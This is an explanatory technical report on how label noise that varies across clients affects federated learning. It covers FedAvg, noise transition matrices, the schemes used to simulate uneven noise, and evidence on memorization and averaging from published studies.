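# Label noise that varies across clients in federated learning

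## What is federated learning, and how can label noise differ between clients?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, which can be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the updated model, but never the data, to a central server that combines the results. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name and the standard algorithm. Its clients were phones, and people labelled the data through ordinary use, with almost no extra work. The next word a person types is the right answer for a model that predicts words, and deleting or sharing a photo serves as a rough label.

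In most later uses, a person or a program has to label the data, and some labels are wrong. Since each client labels its own data, clients differ in how many mistakes they make and which kinds. The open question is how this unevenness affects the shared model, beyond the harm the same number of wrong labels would do if they were spread evenly across clients.

### One round of FedAvg

The standard algorithm is FedAvg, short for federated averaging. It runs in rounds, and Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FNBench*, a benchmark of training methods for noisy labels, break a round into four steps:

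1. The server chooses a set of clients $S_t$ and sends them the current shared model $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ trains the model on its own data and ends up with a local model $w_t^k$.
3. The clients send their local models back.
4. The server averages the local models into the next shared model:

$$w_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k\, w_t^k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}$$

Here $w$ is the model's parameters and $n_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ holds, so the denominator is the total number of examples at the chosen clients. If three clients hold 600, 300 and 100 examples, each parameter of the new model is 0.6 times the first client's value, plus 0.3 times the second's and 0.1 times the third's. A client's weight in this average depends only on how many examples it holds, so a hospital with 600 carelessly labeled scans has six times the weight of one with 100 carefully labeled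 scans.

A local epoch is one pass of a client over its own data, and clients usually make several before sending an update to the server (five in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues). Phones have reasonably fast processors but slow connections, so it is more efficient to compute more and send less. McMahan and colleagues cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 this way. If every client instead took a single gradient step on all its data, averaging would amount to ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. With more local steps, the local models drift apart before the server averages them. All clients in a round start from the same $w_t$ because averaging networks with different starting points can work poorly. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters, the result was bad, but when the two shared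 a starting point, the average performed better than either network.

Often only a sample of the clients trains in each round, which is called partial participation. This is because phones may be offline or not charging, and because adding more clients per round brings diminishing returns. Experiments commonly use 100 clients, with 10 training per round. Sampling makes the share of bad labels change from round to round even though no client's data changes. If 20 of the 100 clients are noisy, about one round in ten includes no noisy clients and about one in nine includes four or more (own calculation).

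### IID data and class skew

If all the examples were shuffled and dealt out to the clients, every client's data would have the same distribution. Such data is called IID, for "independent and identically distributed". Real clients' data is rarely IID. For example, a cancer center sees a higher proportion of tumors than a general hospital does. This difference in class proportions is called class skew.

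Experimenters create class skew artificially from a public dataset. McMahan and colleagues sorted handwritten digits by class, cut them into shards and gave each client two shards, so that most clients held about two digits. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, made the degree of skew adjustable by using the Dirichlet distribution, whose random draws are sets of proportions that add up to one. For each of 100 clients they drew class proportions $q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$, where $p$ is the overall class mix, and gave the client 500 images in those proportions from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. When the concentration parameter $\alpha$ is very large, all clients have the same mix. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, each client holds a single class.

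Papers on noisy labels usually quote this one number. Jiang and colleagues use 0.5 and 1.0, while *FedNoisy* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), another benchmark, uses 0.1. Comparing values requires care because Hsu's notation divides $\alpha$ among the ten classes. At $\alpha = 0.5$, two random images from one client then have about a 70% chance of belonging to the same class, compared with 10% under IID. If a program applies 0.5 to each class separately, the chance is only 25% (own calculation).

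Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FedCorr*, split the data differently. They first toss a weighted coin for every client and class to decide whether the client holds that class, then use Dirichlet proportions to divide each class among its holders. Clients also end up with different amounts of data, so FedAvg gives them different weights, whereas Hsu and colleagues gave every client the same amount.

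### Noise rates and transition matrices

Label noise means that the label in the data, $\tilde{y}$, is not always the true class $y$. The noise rate $\varepsilon_k$ is the fraction of client $k$'s labels that are wrong. The transition matrix $T_k$ breaks this down by class. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$, $T_k(i,j)$, is the probability that client $k$ gives the label $j$ to an example whose true class is $i$. Each row sums to one, and the diagonal entries are the probabilities that examples of each class are labeled correctly.

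Two patterns dominate the experiments. *Symmetric noise* spreads the wrong labels of a class equally over all other classes. *Pair-flip noise* sends them all to one other class. With four classes and a noise rate of 30%, the symmetric matrix is:

| True class | labeled cat | labeled dog | labeled wolf | labeled fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| dog | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
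| wolf | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| fox | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The pair-flip matrix, in the cyclic form that *Co-teaching* (2018) made familiar, has the same diagonal:

| True class | labeled cat | labeled dog | labeled wolf | labeled fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| wolf | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| fox | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

The difference between pair-flip and symmetric noise matters most at high noise rates. Under pair-flip noise, the wrong label is more common than the right one once the rate exceeds 50%, but under symmetric noise the right label stays the most common up to a rate of 75% with four classes and 90% with ten (own calculation).

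*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a widely used survey, calls noise asymmetric whenever some wrong labels are more likely than others (a dog is more likely to be mislabeled as a cat than as a fish) and treats pair noise as the strict special case. But federated papers mostly use the two terms interchangeably.

Symmetric noise also has two versions, which the survey *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) calls "symm-inc" and "symm-exc". They differ in whether the random replacement label can be the true one. Xu and colleagues draw replacements from all classes, so with ten classes a tenth of the replaced labels are still correct, and a nominal noise level of 50% is really 45%.

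A client's noise rate depends on its class mix as well as on its matrix. If $\pi_k(i)$ is the share of class $i$ at client $k$, then

$$\varepsilon_k = \sum_i \pi_k(i)\,\bigl(1 - T_k(i,i)\bigr)$$

Suppose doctors at a general hospital and a cancer center both miss 30% of tumors and report a tumor on 5% of healthy scans, so their noise matrices are identical. The noise rate is 7.5% at the general hospital if 10% of its scans contain tumors, and 20% at the cancer center if 60% of its scans do (own calculation). Class skew can therefore make noise rates uneven even when the doctors are equally skilled.

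A transition matrix treats all examples of a class alike, even though a blurred scan is more likely to be mislabeled than a sharp one. Instance-dependent noise models let the probability of each label also depend on the example $x$, so it becomes $P(\tilde{y} \mid y, x)$. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) gives the usual motivation, that hard, ambiguous or degraded inputs are mislabeled more often.

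### How often clients err, and where their errors go

Clients can differ in how often their labels are wrong, in which wrong labels they assign, or in both. *FedNoRo* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) calls these the strength and the pattern of the noise. In its example of a difference in pattern, one hospital tends to misread a benign case as healthy and another tends to misread it as malignant, because the two see different patients.

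Most experiments vary how often clients mislabel examples. *A Second Opinion for Every Label* (Peng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that varies only which wrong labels they assign. All 20 clients mislabel 40% of their examples, but each has its own rule for spreading a class's wrong labels over anywhere from one other class to all of them. In the CIFAR-10 version, nine clients give all the mislabeled examples of a class the same wrong label. When the clients' data is pooled, the most common wrong label for a class accounts for an average of only 33% of that class's errors (8% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes), so the pooled noise matrix looks diffuse and describes hardly any individual client.

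Ji, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *FedFixer*, supply a formal definition that covers both kinds of difference. Label noise is client-dependent if each client $k$ has its own transition matrix

$$T^k_{ij} = P_{(X,Y)\sim \mathcal{D}^k}(\tilde{Y} = j \mid Y = i)$$

where $\mathcal{D}^k$ is the distribution of the client's data. The noise is homogeneous if all clients share both $\mathcal{D}^k$ and $T^k$, and heterogeneous otherwise. As they point out, matrices can differ even when the data are IID. But the definition is a broad one: it also counts noise as heterogeneous if every client applies the same symmetric matrix and they merely hold different classes. For the question of whether uneven noise does extra harm, it is cleaner to reserve "homogeneous" for one noise rate and one matrix across all clients, and to treat class skew as a separate matter.

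Liang and colleagues draw roughly that distinction between what they call globalized and localized noise. In globalized noise, one noise matrix corrupts the whole dataset before it is split among clients. In localized noise, each client has its own noise rate and matrix, and labels flip only among the classes that the client holds. For example, a dentist may confuse two dental diseases but will not write "lung cancer". *FedRG* (2026) adopts the same restriction, which is realistic but also changes how errors are distributed among the wrong labels. At a 40% symmetric noise rate, a client with all ten classes has 4.4% of each class flipped to each wrong label, whereas a client with only three classes has 20% flipped to each of the other two. With two classes, symmetric and pair-flip noise are identical. When classes are skewed across clients, globalized and localized noise therefore differ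 in which wrong labels appear as well as in how much noise rates vary between clients.

Wu and colleagues go furthest toward realism. In their *heterogeneous instance-dependent noise*, the probability of a wrong label depends on the image and also on the mix of data at the client:

$$\Pr(\bar{Y}=\bar{y} \mid Y=y, X=x) = M_{\bar{y},y,x}\bigl(p_i(x,y)\bigr)$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the noisy label, $p_i(x,y)$ is the data distribution of client $i$, and $M$ is a transition matrix for the single image $x$. To produce such noise, they train a separate neural network on the clean data of each client they want to make noisy. They then pick the examples to mislabel at random, favoring those for which the network gives the true class a low probability, and draw each wrong label from the network's predictions. Networks trained on different data make different mistakes, so each client gets its own noise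 pattern. The weakness of this method is that the noise imitates the mistakes of networks rather than those of people, an objection that *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* raises to noise built from prediction errors in general.

### Why label quality differs, and why the server cannot check it

Good labels are expensive, and clients economize in different ways. Jiang and colleagues sort the causes into three groups:

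- **Automatic labels.** A client collects images from websites and takes keywords from the surrounding text as labels, or lets an imperfect model do the labeling. Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs labeled from web text, has about 39% wrong labels.
- **Too little expertise.** Medical images need specialists, who are scarce, and a client on a budget may turn to crowd workers instead. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10-N, which crowd workers relabeled, about 40% of the labels are wrong.
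- **Weak incentives.** A client that gains little from taking part has little reason to label carefully. Some are free riders, and a few may be attackers who mislabel on purpose.

These two datasets sit at the bad end. Song and colleagues cite a range of 8.0% to 38.5% wrong labels for real-world datasets.

Other authors add causes that vary from client to client. Xu and colleagues mention annotators' skill and bias and unreliable hardware. Kim, Kim and Yun (2024), in *Revisiting Early-Learning Regularization*, describe hospital records in which difficult terminology, typing errors and misunderstandings corrupt the labels. *Labeling Chaos to Learning Harmony* (2022) emphasizes the user's willingness or ability to annotate correctly.

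In an ordinary project, an engineer could inspect the dataset for label errors. In federated learning, the server receives parameters and example counts, while the images and labels stay with the clients. Ali and Arafa (2026) note in *FB-NLL* that no central node can access all the data and monitor its quality. *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (2025) also attributes this problem to the privacy rule that makes federated learning attractive. The clients can't easily check their labels either because, as Peng and colleagues note, each site annotates alone, with nobody to cross-check its work.

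### How experimenters simulate uneven noise

Researchers mostly start with a clean dataset, split it among simulated clients and corrupt labels on purpose, so that they know which labels are wrong. Five schemes for choosing the noise rates are common.

*Federated Noisy Client Learning* (Tam, Li and colleagues, 2021) contributed two schemes for varying label noise across clients. In the all-or-nothing scheme, each client is clean with probability 0.8 (or 0.7), and otherwise all its labels are corrupt, as with a broken sensor. In the other, each client's noise rate is drawn from a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1, with center 0.3 and width 0.4 or 0.45. This represents hospitals that all make mistakes, but at different rates.

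Liang and colleagues draw each client's noise rate from a uniform range, by default 0.3 to 0.5, and compare the result with a fixed rate of 0.4. Jiang and colleagues increase the noise rate linearly with the client's index, from 0 at the first client to 0.4 or 0.8 at the last.

The most copied scheme is probably that of Xu and colleagues. Each client is noisy with probability $\rho$, and a noisy client's noise level is drawn uniformly between a minimum $\tau$ and 1. Ji and colleagues use this scheme unchanged. Kim and colleagues make $\rho$ a fixed share of clients instead of a probability, as do Wu and colleagues, who also set an upper limit on the noise rate. *Labeling Chaos to Learning Harmony* uses a simpler scheme in which all noisy clients have the same noise level. It also includes a variant where the "clean" clients have a tenth of that level, since few real clients have perfectly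 labeled data.

These schemes differ greatly in how unevenly they spread noise across clients. The table, calculated for this report, gives the mean and standard deviation of the clients' noise rates, assuming clients of equal size. The rows for Xu's scheme assume ten classes and account for replacement labels that happen to be correct.

| Scheme | Setting | Average noise rate | Spread between clients |
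|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing (Tam and colleagues) | 20% of clients noisy | 20% | 40 points |
| All-or-nothing (Tam and colleagues) | 30% of clients noisy | 30% | 46 points |
| Truncated Gaussian (Tam and colleagues) | center 0.3, width 0.4 | 42% | 25 points |
| Truncated Gaussian (Tam and colleagues) | center 0.3, width 0.45 | 43% | 26 points |
| Uniform range (Liang and colleagues) | 0.3 to 0.5 | 40% | 6 points |
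| Linear ramp (Jiang and colleagues) | 0 to 0.8 | 40% | 23 points |
| Noisy share with minimum (Xu and colleagues) | $\rho = 0.5$, $\tau = 0.3$ | 29% | 32 points |
| Noisy share with minimum (Xu and colleagues) | $\rho = 1$, $\tau = 0.5$ | 68% | 13 points |
| Equal rates, different destinations (Peng and colleagues) | 40% everywhere | 40% | 0 points |

Papers describe nearly all of these settings as heterogeneous noise, but the spread in noise rates ranges from 0 to 46 points. The average rate also varies. Going from $\rho = 0.5$, $\tau = 0.3$ to $\rho = 1$, $\tau = 0.5$ more than doubles the amount of noise but makes the clients more alike, so if accuracy falls between those two settings, uneven rates are unlikely to be the cause. The wider of Tam's bell curves also has slightly more noise on average than the narrower one, because the cut at zero removes more of its lower tail. A fair test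 of unevenness has to hold the average fixed, as Liang and colleagues do, though they chose a mild spread.

### Two meanings of "uniform noise"

"Uniform noise" has two meanings in this literature. In Song's survey and much of the general work on noisy labels, it is another term for symmetric noise, meaning that the wrong labels are spread evenly over the classes. Elsewhere it means that the noise is spread evenly over the clients, as in an extra experiment in *FedPCA* (2025) with label noise "uniformly distributed across all clients".

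Whether label noise is spread evenly over classes is independent of whether it is the same at every client. Ali and Arafa call one of their noise models uniform but let its rate vary from user to user, down to zero for some. Rates drawn from a uniform distribution, such as Liang's 0.3 to 0.5, also differ between clients. Using "symmetric" for an even spread over classes and "homogeneous" for identical noise at every client avoids the ambiguity of "uniform".

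## How does a wrong label on one client reach the shared model?

A wrong label stays on its client, so it can harm the shared model only through the parameters that the client sends. The label changes the gradient of a single example, which changes the client's parameters during its local epochs, and the server then averages those parameters with the ones from other clients.

### The gradient from one wrong label

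For each image, a classification network computes a score $z_c$ for every class $c$ and turns the scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$ of the labeled class, which equals $-z_{\text{label}} + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative with respect to each score is the prediction minus the label:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - y_c$$

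Here $y_c$ is 1 for the labeled class and 0 for all others. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises the score of the labeled class and lowers the rest. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, write the gradient for all the parameters $\Theta$ as

$$\nabla L(\Theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i\,(p_i - y_i)$$

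where $J_i$ records how strongly each score for image $i$ responds to each parameter. The label appears only in the difference $p_i - y_i$. If a client labels a photo of a dog as a wolf, two entries of that difference change sign: training now lowers the score for dog and raises the score for wolf.

The size of the gradient depends on the probability the network already assigns to the true class. The table gives the length of the vector $p - y$ for a dog photo in a four-class problem, with the remaining probability split equally among the other three classes (own calculation).

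| Predicted probability of "dog" | Push if labeled dog | Push if labeled wolf | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (untrained) | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 3 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.39 | 40 |

At the start of training, a wrong label affects the network as much as a right one, but the right labels have more influence overall because there are more of them. Once the network recognizes dogs, correctly labeled dogs produce almost no gradient, while a mislabeled dog produces a larger one than before. Liu and colleagues proved that this happens even in a linear classifier separating two clusters of points. Early in training, the gradient points roughly toward the correct boundary. Then the terms from clean examples shrink, the terms from wrong labels grow, and the classifier eventually fits every wrong label.

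Measurements on real networks are consistent with this. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 images a random wrong label and trained a small network on a single machine. In the middle of training, the mislabeled images contributed about as much to the gradient's size as the correctly labeled 90%. The two contributions also pointed in nearly opposite directions, so each canceled much of the other. Their cosine similarity, which is −1 for exactly opposite vectors, stayed below −0.75 for most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels.

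### What the wrong labels ask for on average

One mislabeled dog pushes toward one wrong class. A client with thousands of images makes many mistakes, and because the gradient is linear in the label, their expected effect depends only on the average label. Under symmetric noise with $C$ classes and noise rate $\varepsilon$, each wrong label has probability $\varepsilon/(C-1)$. For an image of true class $i$, write $e_i$ for the vector with a 1 at class $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $u$ for the even spread with $1/C$ everywhere. The average label is then

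$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde y] = (1-\varepsilon)\,e_i + \frac{\varepsilon}{C-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e_j = \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon C}{C-1}\right) e_i + \frac{\varepsilon C}{C-1}\,u$$

The second step adds the true class's term to the sum, so that the sum covers all classes, and subtracts the same amount from the first term. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels via Regularization between Representations* (2021) contains the same rearrangement for the expected loss. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) instead starts from a noise model that, with probability $p$, discards the true label and draws a new one uniformly from all the classes. This $p$ equals $\varepsilon C/(C-1)$, which is also the nominal noise level in the scheme of Xu and colleagues.

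With ten classes, the true label keeps a weight of 0.56 at a noise rate of 40% and 0.11 at 80%. The gradient splits in the same proportions. At 80%, the pull toward the true label is a ninth as strong as with clean labels, and the other eight ninths of the weight pulls the model toward giving every class equal probability. The true label's weight reaches zero at 90%, where the labels carry no information.

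Cross-entropy is lowest on average when the network's prediction equals the average label. At a 40% noise rate, a network that learned only averages would therefore give the true class 60% and each wrong class 4.4%, so it would still choose the right class, but with less confidence. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves a stronger result for losses that, unlike cross-entropy, have a constant sum over all possible labels: below the same limit of $(C-1)/C$, the best classifier for the noisy data is also the best one for the clean data.

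Under pair-flip noise, the average label is $1-\varepsilon$ for the true class and $\varepsilon$ for its one rival. For ten classes (own calculation):

| Noise | Rate | Average label, true class | Average label, strongest wrong class | Lead of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 40% | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Pair-flip | 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Symmetric | 80% | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
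| Pair-flip | 80% | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.60 |

Under symmetric noise, the true class's lead over the most common wrong class is still $1 - \varepsilon C/(C-1)$. Under pair-flip noise, it is $1 - 2\varepsilon$, so when more than 50% of labels are flipped, a network that learns the average label perfectly predicts the wrong class, and more data from the same client reinforces the error.

Clients with correct labels can outweigh a client with wrong ones. If half of the clients (all the same size) label 80% of their dogs as wolves and the other half make no mistakes, the average label over all the dogs is 0.6 dog and 0.4 wolf (own calculation). The noisy clients' local models learn "wolf", while a model fitted to the pooled data would learn "dog". The shared model may resemble either one, depending on how much local training changes the models before the server averages them.

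### Memorization during local epochs

The averages above describe a large supply of labels, but a client has a fixed and often small set. A client with 50 dog photos and 40% symmetric noise will label about 2.2 of them as each wrong class, give or take 1.5 (own calculation). Its mistakes therefore lean toward some classes by chance, and another client's mistakes lean toward others. This hardly matters in the first pass over the data, because most of the dog photos are still labeled as dogs. But later passes reuse the same wrong labels, with no new ones to cancel them out, so each local epoch pushes the parameters further in a direction that only this client's data supports.

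That process ends in memorization, when the network reproduces the wrong label for that particular image. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) showed that networks usually learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual ones. When Liu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random, it first predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled images but later switched to their wrong labels. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) adds that once a network has memorized the labels of a group of similar images, it assigns each wrong class a probability in proportion to how often it occurs in the group. If one of five near-identical dog images is labeled "wolf", the network gives "wolf" a 20% probability for all five.

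*Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) found that networks needed more passes over the training data to fit random labels than true ones. It trained networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of about 3,000 to 50,000 images, once with true labels and once with completely random ones. The number of passes needed to fit 95% of the training labels followed $a + b/n$, where $n$ is the number of images. For true labels $a$ was about 10, for random ones it was about 35, and $b$ was close to 75,000 in both cases. By this formula, a client with 5,000 images would need about 25 passes to fit true labels and 50 to fit random ones (own calculation).

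Federated experiments vary widely around those numbers. In the benchmark of Jiang and colleagues, a client takes part in about 12 of the 120 rounds with five local epochs each, so the network is trained on each example about 60 times. The default setting of Liang and colleagues has 500 rounds, five local epochs and full participation, which makes 2,500 times (own calculation). The comparison is rough, since Attri and Guth randomized every label and did not average their networks between passes. But it suggests that the five or ten local epochs of a single round are too few to memorize most wrong labels from scratch. Memorization would have to build up over many rounds despite the averaging.

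Networks memorize human labeling mistakes more easily than random ones, because people tend to err on misleading or ambiguous images. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) found this difference when it compared crowd workers' labels for CIFAR-10 with synthetic noise that had the same transition matrix.

Local models drift apart more as the number of local epochs rises, and this drift also has causes unrelated to label quality. *Fractional-Order Federated Learning* (2026) traces it to gradients biased toward each client's own data. In experiments with strong class skew, *FedGPS* (2025) found that accuracy fell for most methods as local epochs increased. Neither paper isolates label noise. A client with wrong labels also has a biased gradient, so it should cause the same drift, but measuring how much the noise adds would require an experiment that varies local epochs and noise together.

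### What survives averaging

Because all clients in a round start from the same model, averaging their models also averages the changes they made during their local epochs. With ten clients of equal size, one client's wrong labels shift the average by a tenth of the amount they shifted that client's own parameters. The server then sends the averaged model to every client in the next round, so even clients with perfect labels start from parameters that the wrong labels have shifted.

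A client with a tenth of the weight in the average can still have a large effect, because it pushes the shared model in the same direction each round. Suppose its local training closes half of the remaining gap between the shared model and full memorization of its wrong labels, and that averaging the parameters averages this progress too, which is only approximately true of networks. If the other nine clients leave the change alone, the shared model has memorized 5% after one round and 64% after twenty. If each of the others undoes 5% of the existing memorization per round, it levels off at about 53% (own calculation). Averaging slows memorization, but only contrary training at other clients limits it. With partial participation, the client is absent from most rounds, which gives the others more time to undo its effect.

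Recent direct evidence comes from Peng and colleagues, who split every client's data in half and used FedAvg to train one model on the first halves of all 20 clients and another on the second halves. Each wrong label was therefore used to train only one of the two models. On CIFAR-10-N, which has labels from crowd workers, the model trained on the wrong labels reproduced 64.2% of them, while the other model gave the same wrong answer for 13.0%. On CIFAR-100-N, the figures were 68.1% and 12.4%. Only one client held each image, so the shared model had learned individual clients' mistakes despite 60 rounds of averaging over 20 clients. In a separate run on CIFAR-100 with synthetic noise, the shared model had memorized 41.1% of the wrong labels by round 250, even with a loss function that resists label noise.

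The second number in each pair measures how often a model that never trained on a particular wrong label still predicts it. This can happen because the image is confusing or because the model learned a general habit from the training data, such as calling huskies wolves. With synthetic noise that differed from client to client, it happened for only 4.9% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% on CIFAR-100. Peng and colleagues suspected that averaging dilutes confusions peculiar to one client more than confusions that many clients share. To test this, they kept the same images mislabeled at the same clients and changed only the wrong classes, so that clients now tended to confuse a given class with the same others. Agreement with unseen wrong labels on CIFAR-10 rose from 4.7% to 11.2%. Nothing else differed between the two runs, so the shared confusions must have caused the increase. This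 is stronger evidence about cause than any of the measurements inside models described below.

The shared model can memorize wrong labels without the familiar rise and fall in test accuracy. Jiang and colleagues saw that pattern when all clients had the same noise rate and IID data, but not consistently when the rates differed. They concluded that memorization cannot fully explain the effects of noisy labels in federated learning. That may be right, but an accuracy curve is an indirect sign of memorization, and Peng's comparison detects memorization without using an accuracy curve.

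Memorizing a wrong label for one dog also does not necessarily worsen the model's answers for other dogs. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks with different starting parameters on the same random labels. The networks agreed on the training images, but on new images they gave confident answers that differed from network to network. The effect of fitting random labels on other images therefore had no common direction across starting points. Clients in a round share starting parameters but have different labels. If their wrong labels affect other images just as inconsistently, averaging should cancel much of the effect.

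### Clean and noisy clients differ most in the deep layers

In 2021, Tam and colleagues were the first to examine the models' internal representations. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly among ten clients, gave five of them 50% symmetric label noise, and trained a nine-layer network with FedAvg for 100 rounds of ten local epochs each. They then fed the same images to all the local models and compared each layer's outputs using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that runs from 0 for unrelated representations to 1 for identical ones.

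Clean and noisy clients' models were very similar in the first layer, which responds to simple features such as edges. Similarity fell with depth, and the final layer, which assigns the class, was among the least similar. The shared model stayed close to the clean clients' models at every depth, although half of the clients were noisy and all had equal weight. Distances between parameters showed the same split. As training went on, clean clients' models ended each round near the new shared model, while noisy clients' models stayed far from it.

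Simple geometry can explain why the average lies closer to the clean clients' models. Suppose all clients' updates share a common part, and each noisy client adds a part of its own, of length $R$, at right angles to everyone else's. With five clean and five noisy clients, the average lies $0.22R$ from the clean clients' models and $0.92R$ from the noisy ones. If all five noisy clients instead made the same mistakes and so added the same part, the average would lie $0.5R$ from both groups (own calculation). Symmetric noise, which Tam and colleagues used, is close to the first case. Their result therefore gives little reason to expect the average to stay close to the clean models when noisy clients systematically confuse the same classes.

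The gap between clean and noisy clients' models would widen with depth almost wherever the damage from wrong labels began. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so small early differences can grow, and the last layer has to differ because clean and noisy clients trained it toward different answers. The widening gap therefore doesn't show that the damage occurs in the deep layers. Tam and colleagues went on to build a method based on the idea that it does, giving less weight to a client's layers the further they are from the shared model's. They did not test the idea causally by swapping layers between clean and noisy clients' models to see which swap restores the accuracy.

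Maini and colleagues ran interventions of that kind, though on a single machine and with random errors in 10% of the labels. They took a fully trained network and reset one layer at a time to its state from earlier in training, before the network had learned the wrong labels. When they reset the last layers, the network could still reproduce those labels almost as well. Next they reset single layers to their initial random values and retrained each on clean examples alone, keeping the rest of the network fixed. For most layers, the network again gave the wrong labels for nearly all the mislabeled images, even though those images were not used in the retraining. The memorized labels must have been recoverable from the other layers. In further tests, the researchers traced them to a few neurons spread through the network. A federated network may behave differently, but the finding weakens the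 case for treating the deep layers as the source of the problem.

### Larger steps and flatter representations

Liang and colleagues measured how far the shared model moves in each round, $\lVert w_t - w_{t-1} \rVert$. They call this the gradient norm, though it measures the combined result of all clients' local epochs rather than a single gradient. With a constant learning rate, the model moved farther per round with noisy labels than with clean ones. This was true for both IID and class-skewed data, and under both homogeneous and heterogeneous noise.

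The gradient formula predicts larger steps. With clean labels, $p - y$ shrinks toward zero as the model improves, but with wrong labels it stays large for some examples. The measurement doesn't show whether the large steps do any harm. They might make the model less accurate, or they might simply mean that a model with noisy labels still has errors to fit when a clean one has finished. Limiting the length of the steps and checking whether accuracy recovers would distinguish these explanations. Liang and colleagues claim only that the quantity might be useful to methods that deal with noisy labels.

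For their benchmark, Jiang and colleagues examined how the finished shared model represents test images. An image's representation is the long list of numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. The singular values of the covariance matrix of these lists show how widely the representations spread along each independent direction. As the noise rate rose, the largest 20 singular values fell clearly, both with IID data and with class skew. Jiang and colleagues call this dimensional collapse, meaning that the representations occupy fewer dimensions and leave less room to tell classes apart.

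They also tried an intervention. During local training they added a penalty on correlations between the dimensions of the representation, which discourages collapse:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SVD} = \frac{1}{d^2}\,\lVert K \rVert_F^2$$

Here $K$ is the correlation matrix of the $d$ dimensions, and the norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Nearly all the training methods tested improved with the penalty. This is stronger evidence than a correlation alone, but the penalty comes from earlier work on class skew that did not consider label noise. If it also helps when labels are clean, as it was designed to, then its success with noisy labels is little evidence that noise does its damage through collapse.

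Smaller singular values may have a simpler explanation, which is that noisy labels call for smaller gaps between class scores. To match the average label under symmetric noise, the score of the true class has to exceed each of the others by $\ln\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(C-1)}{\varepsilon}$. For ten classes, this gap is 2.6 at a 40% noise rate and only 0.8 at 80% (own calculation). With clean labels, widening the gap always lowers the cross-entropy. A network that needs smaller gaps can produce them from representations that lie closer together in every direction. Some of the apparent loss of dimensions may therefore be a reduction in scale, which would not by itself hurt accuracy.

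### A comparison with centralized training, using corrupted inputs

None of these measurements shows whether noise does more harm in federated training than in training on one machine. Hu, Gu and colleagues made that comparison on a large scale in *Understanding the Impact of Data Noise in Federated Learning* (SIGMOD, 2026), but they corrupted the inputs and left the labels correct. They blurred or darkened images, added typing errors to text, and distorted sound, video and tables. By default, they spread the corruption over all ten clients, each of which held a moderately skewed mix of classes and trained for one local epoch per round.

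On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of centralized training stayed near 90% for every type and intensity of corruption, while federated accuracy was lower throughout and depended heavily on the share of corrupted images. To find out why, Hu and colleagues compared the clients' gradients on one task, detecting phishing websites from tabular data. With clean data, the gradients pointed in similar directions. As corruption became more severe, their directions diverged, and some clients' gradients suddenly spiked in size. The researchers suggest that each client fits its own corrupted data, and the server then averages the conflicting updates without accounting for their differences.

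The first stage has good support, at least for that task. The evidence from the spikes is weaker, because the comparison is between the single gradient of centralized training and the largest and smallest of ten clients' gradients, and an extreme value among ten varies more. The paper's results also suggest that class skew is the main amplifier. With strong blur on 70% of the images, federated accuracy fell by 4.7% when the data were IID and by 19.5% when classes were skewed. For the phishing task, the losses were 1.9% and 7.3%. If averaging conflicting updates were enough to cause these losses, accuracy should have fallen further in the IID runs.

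The study also found that federated training was more sensitive to corruption when only a quarter of the clients took part in each round, and less sensitive when a few clients held most of the data. It attributes the second result to large clients outweighing noisy updates from small ones. In one test, half the clients had blurred images and half had darkened ones. Accuracy dropped further than when all clients had blurred images, even though darkening alone did less harm. This shows that differences in input noise between clients can themselves reduce accuracy.

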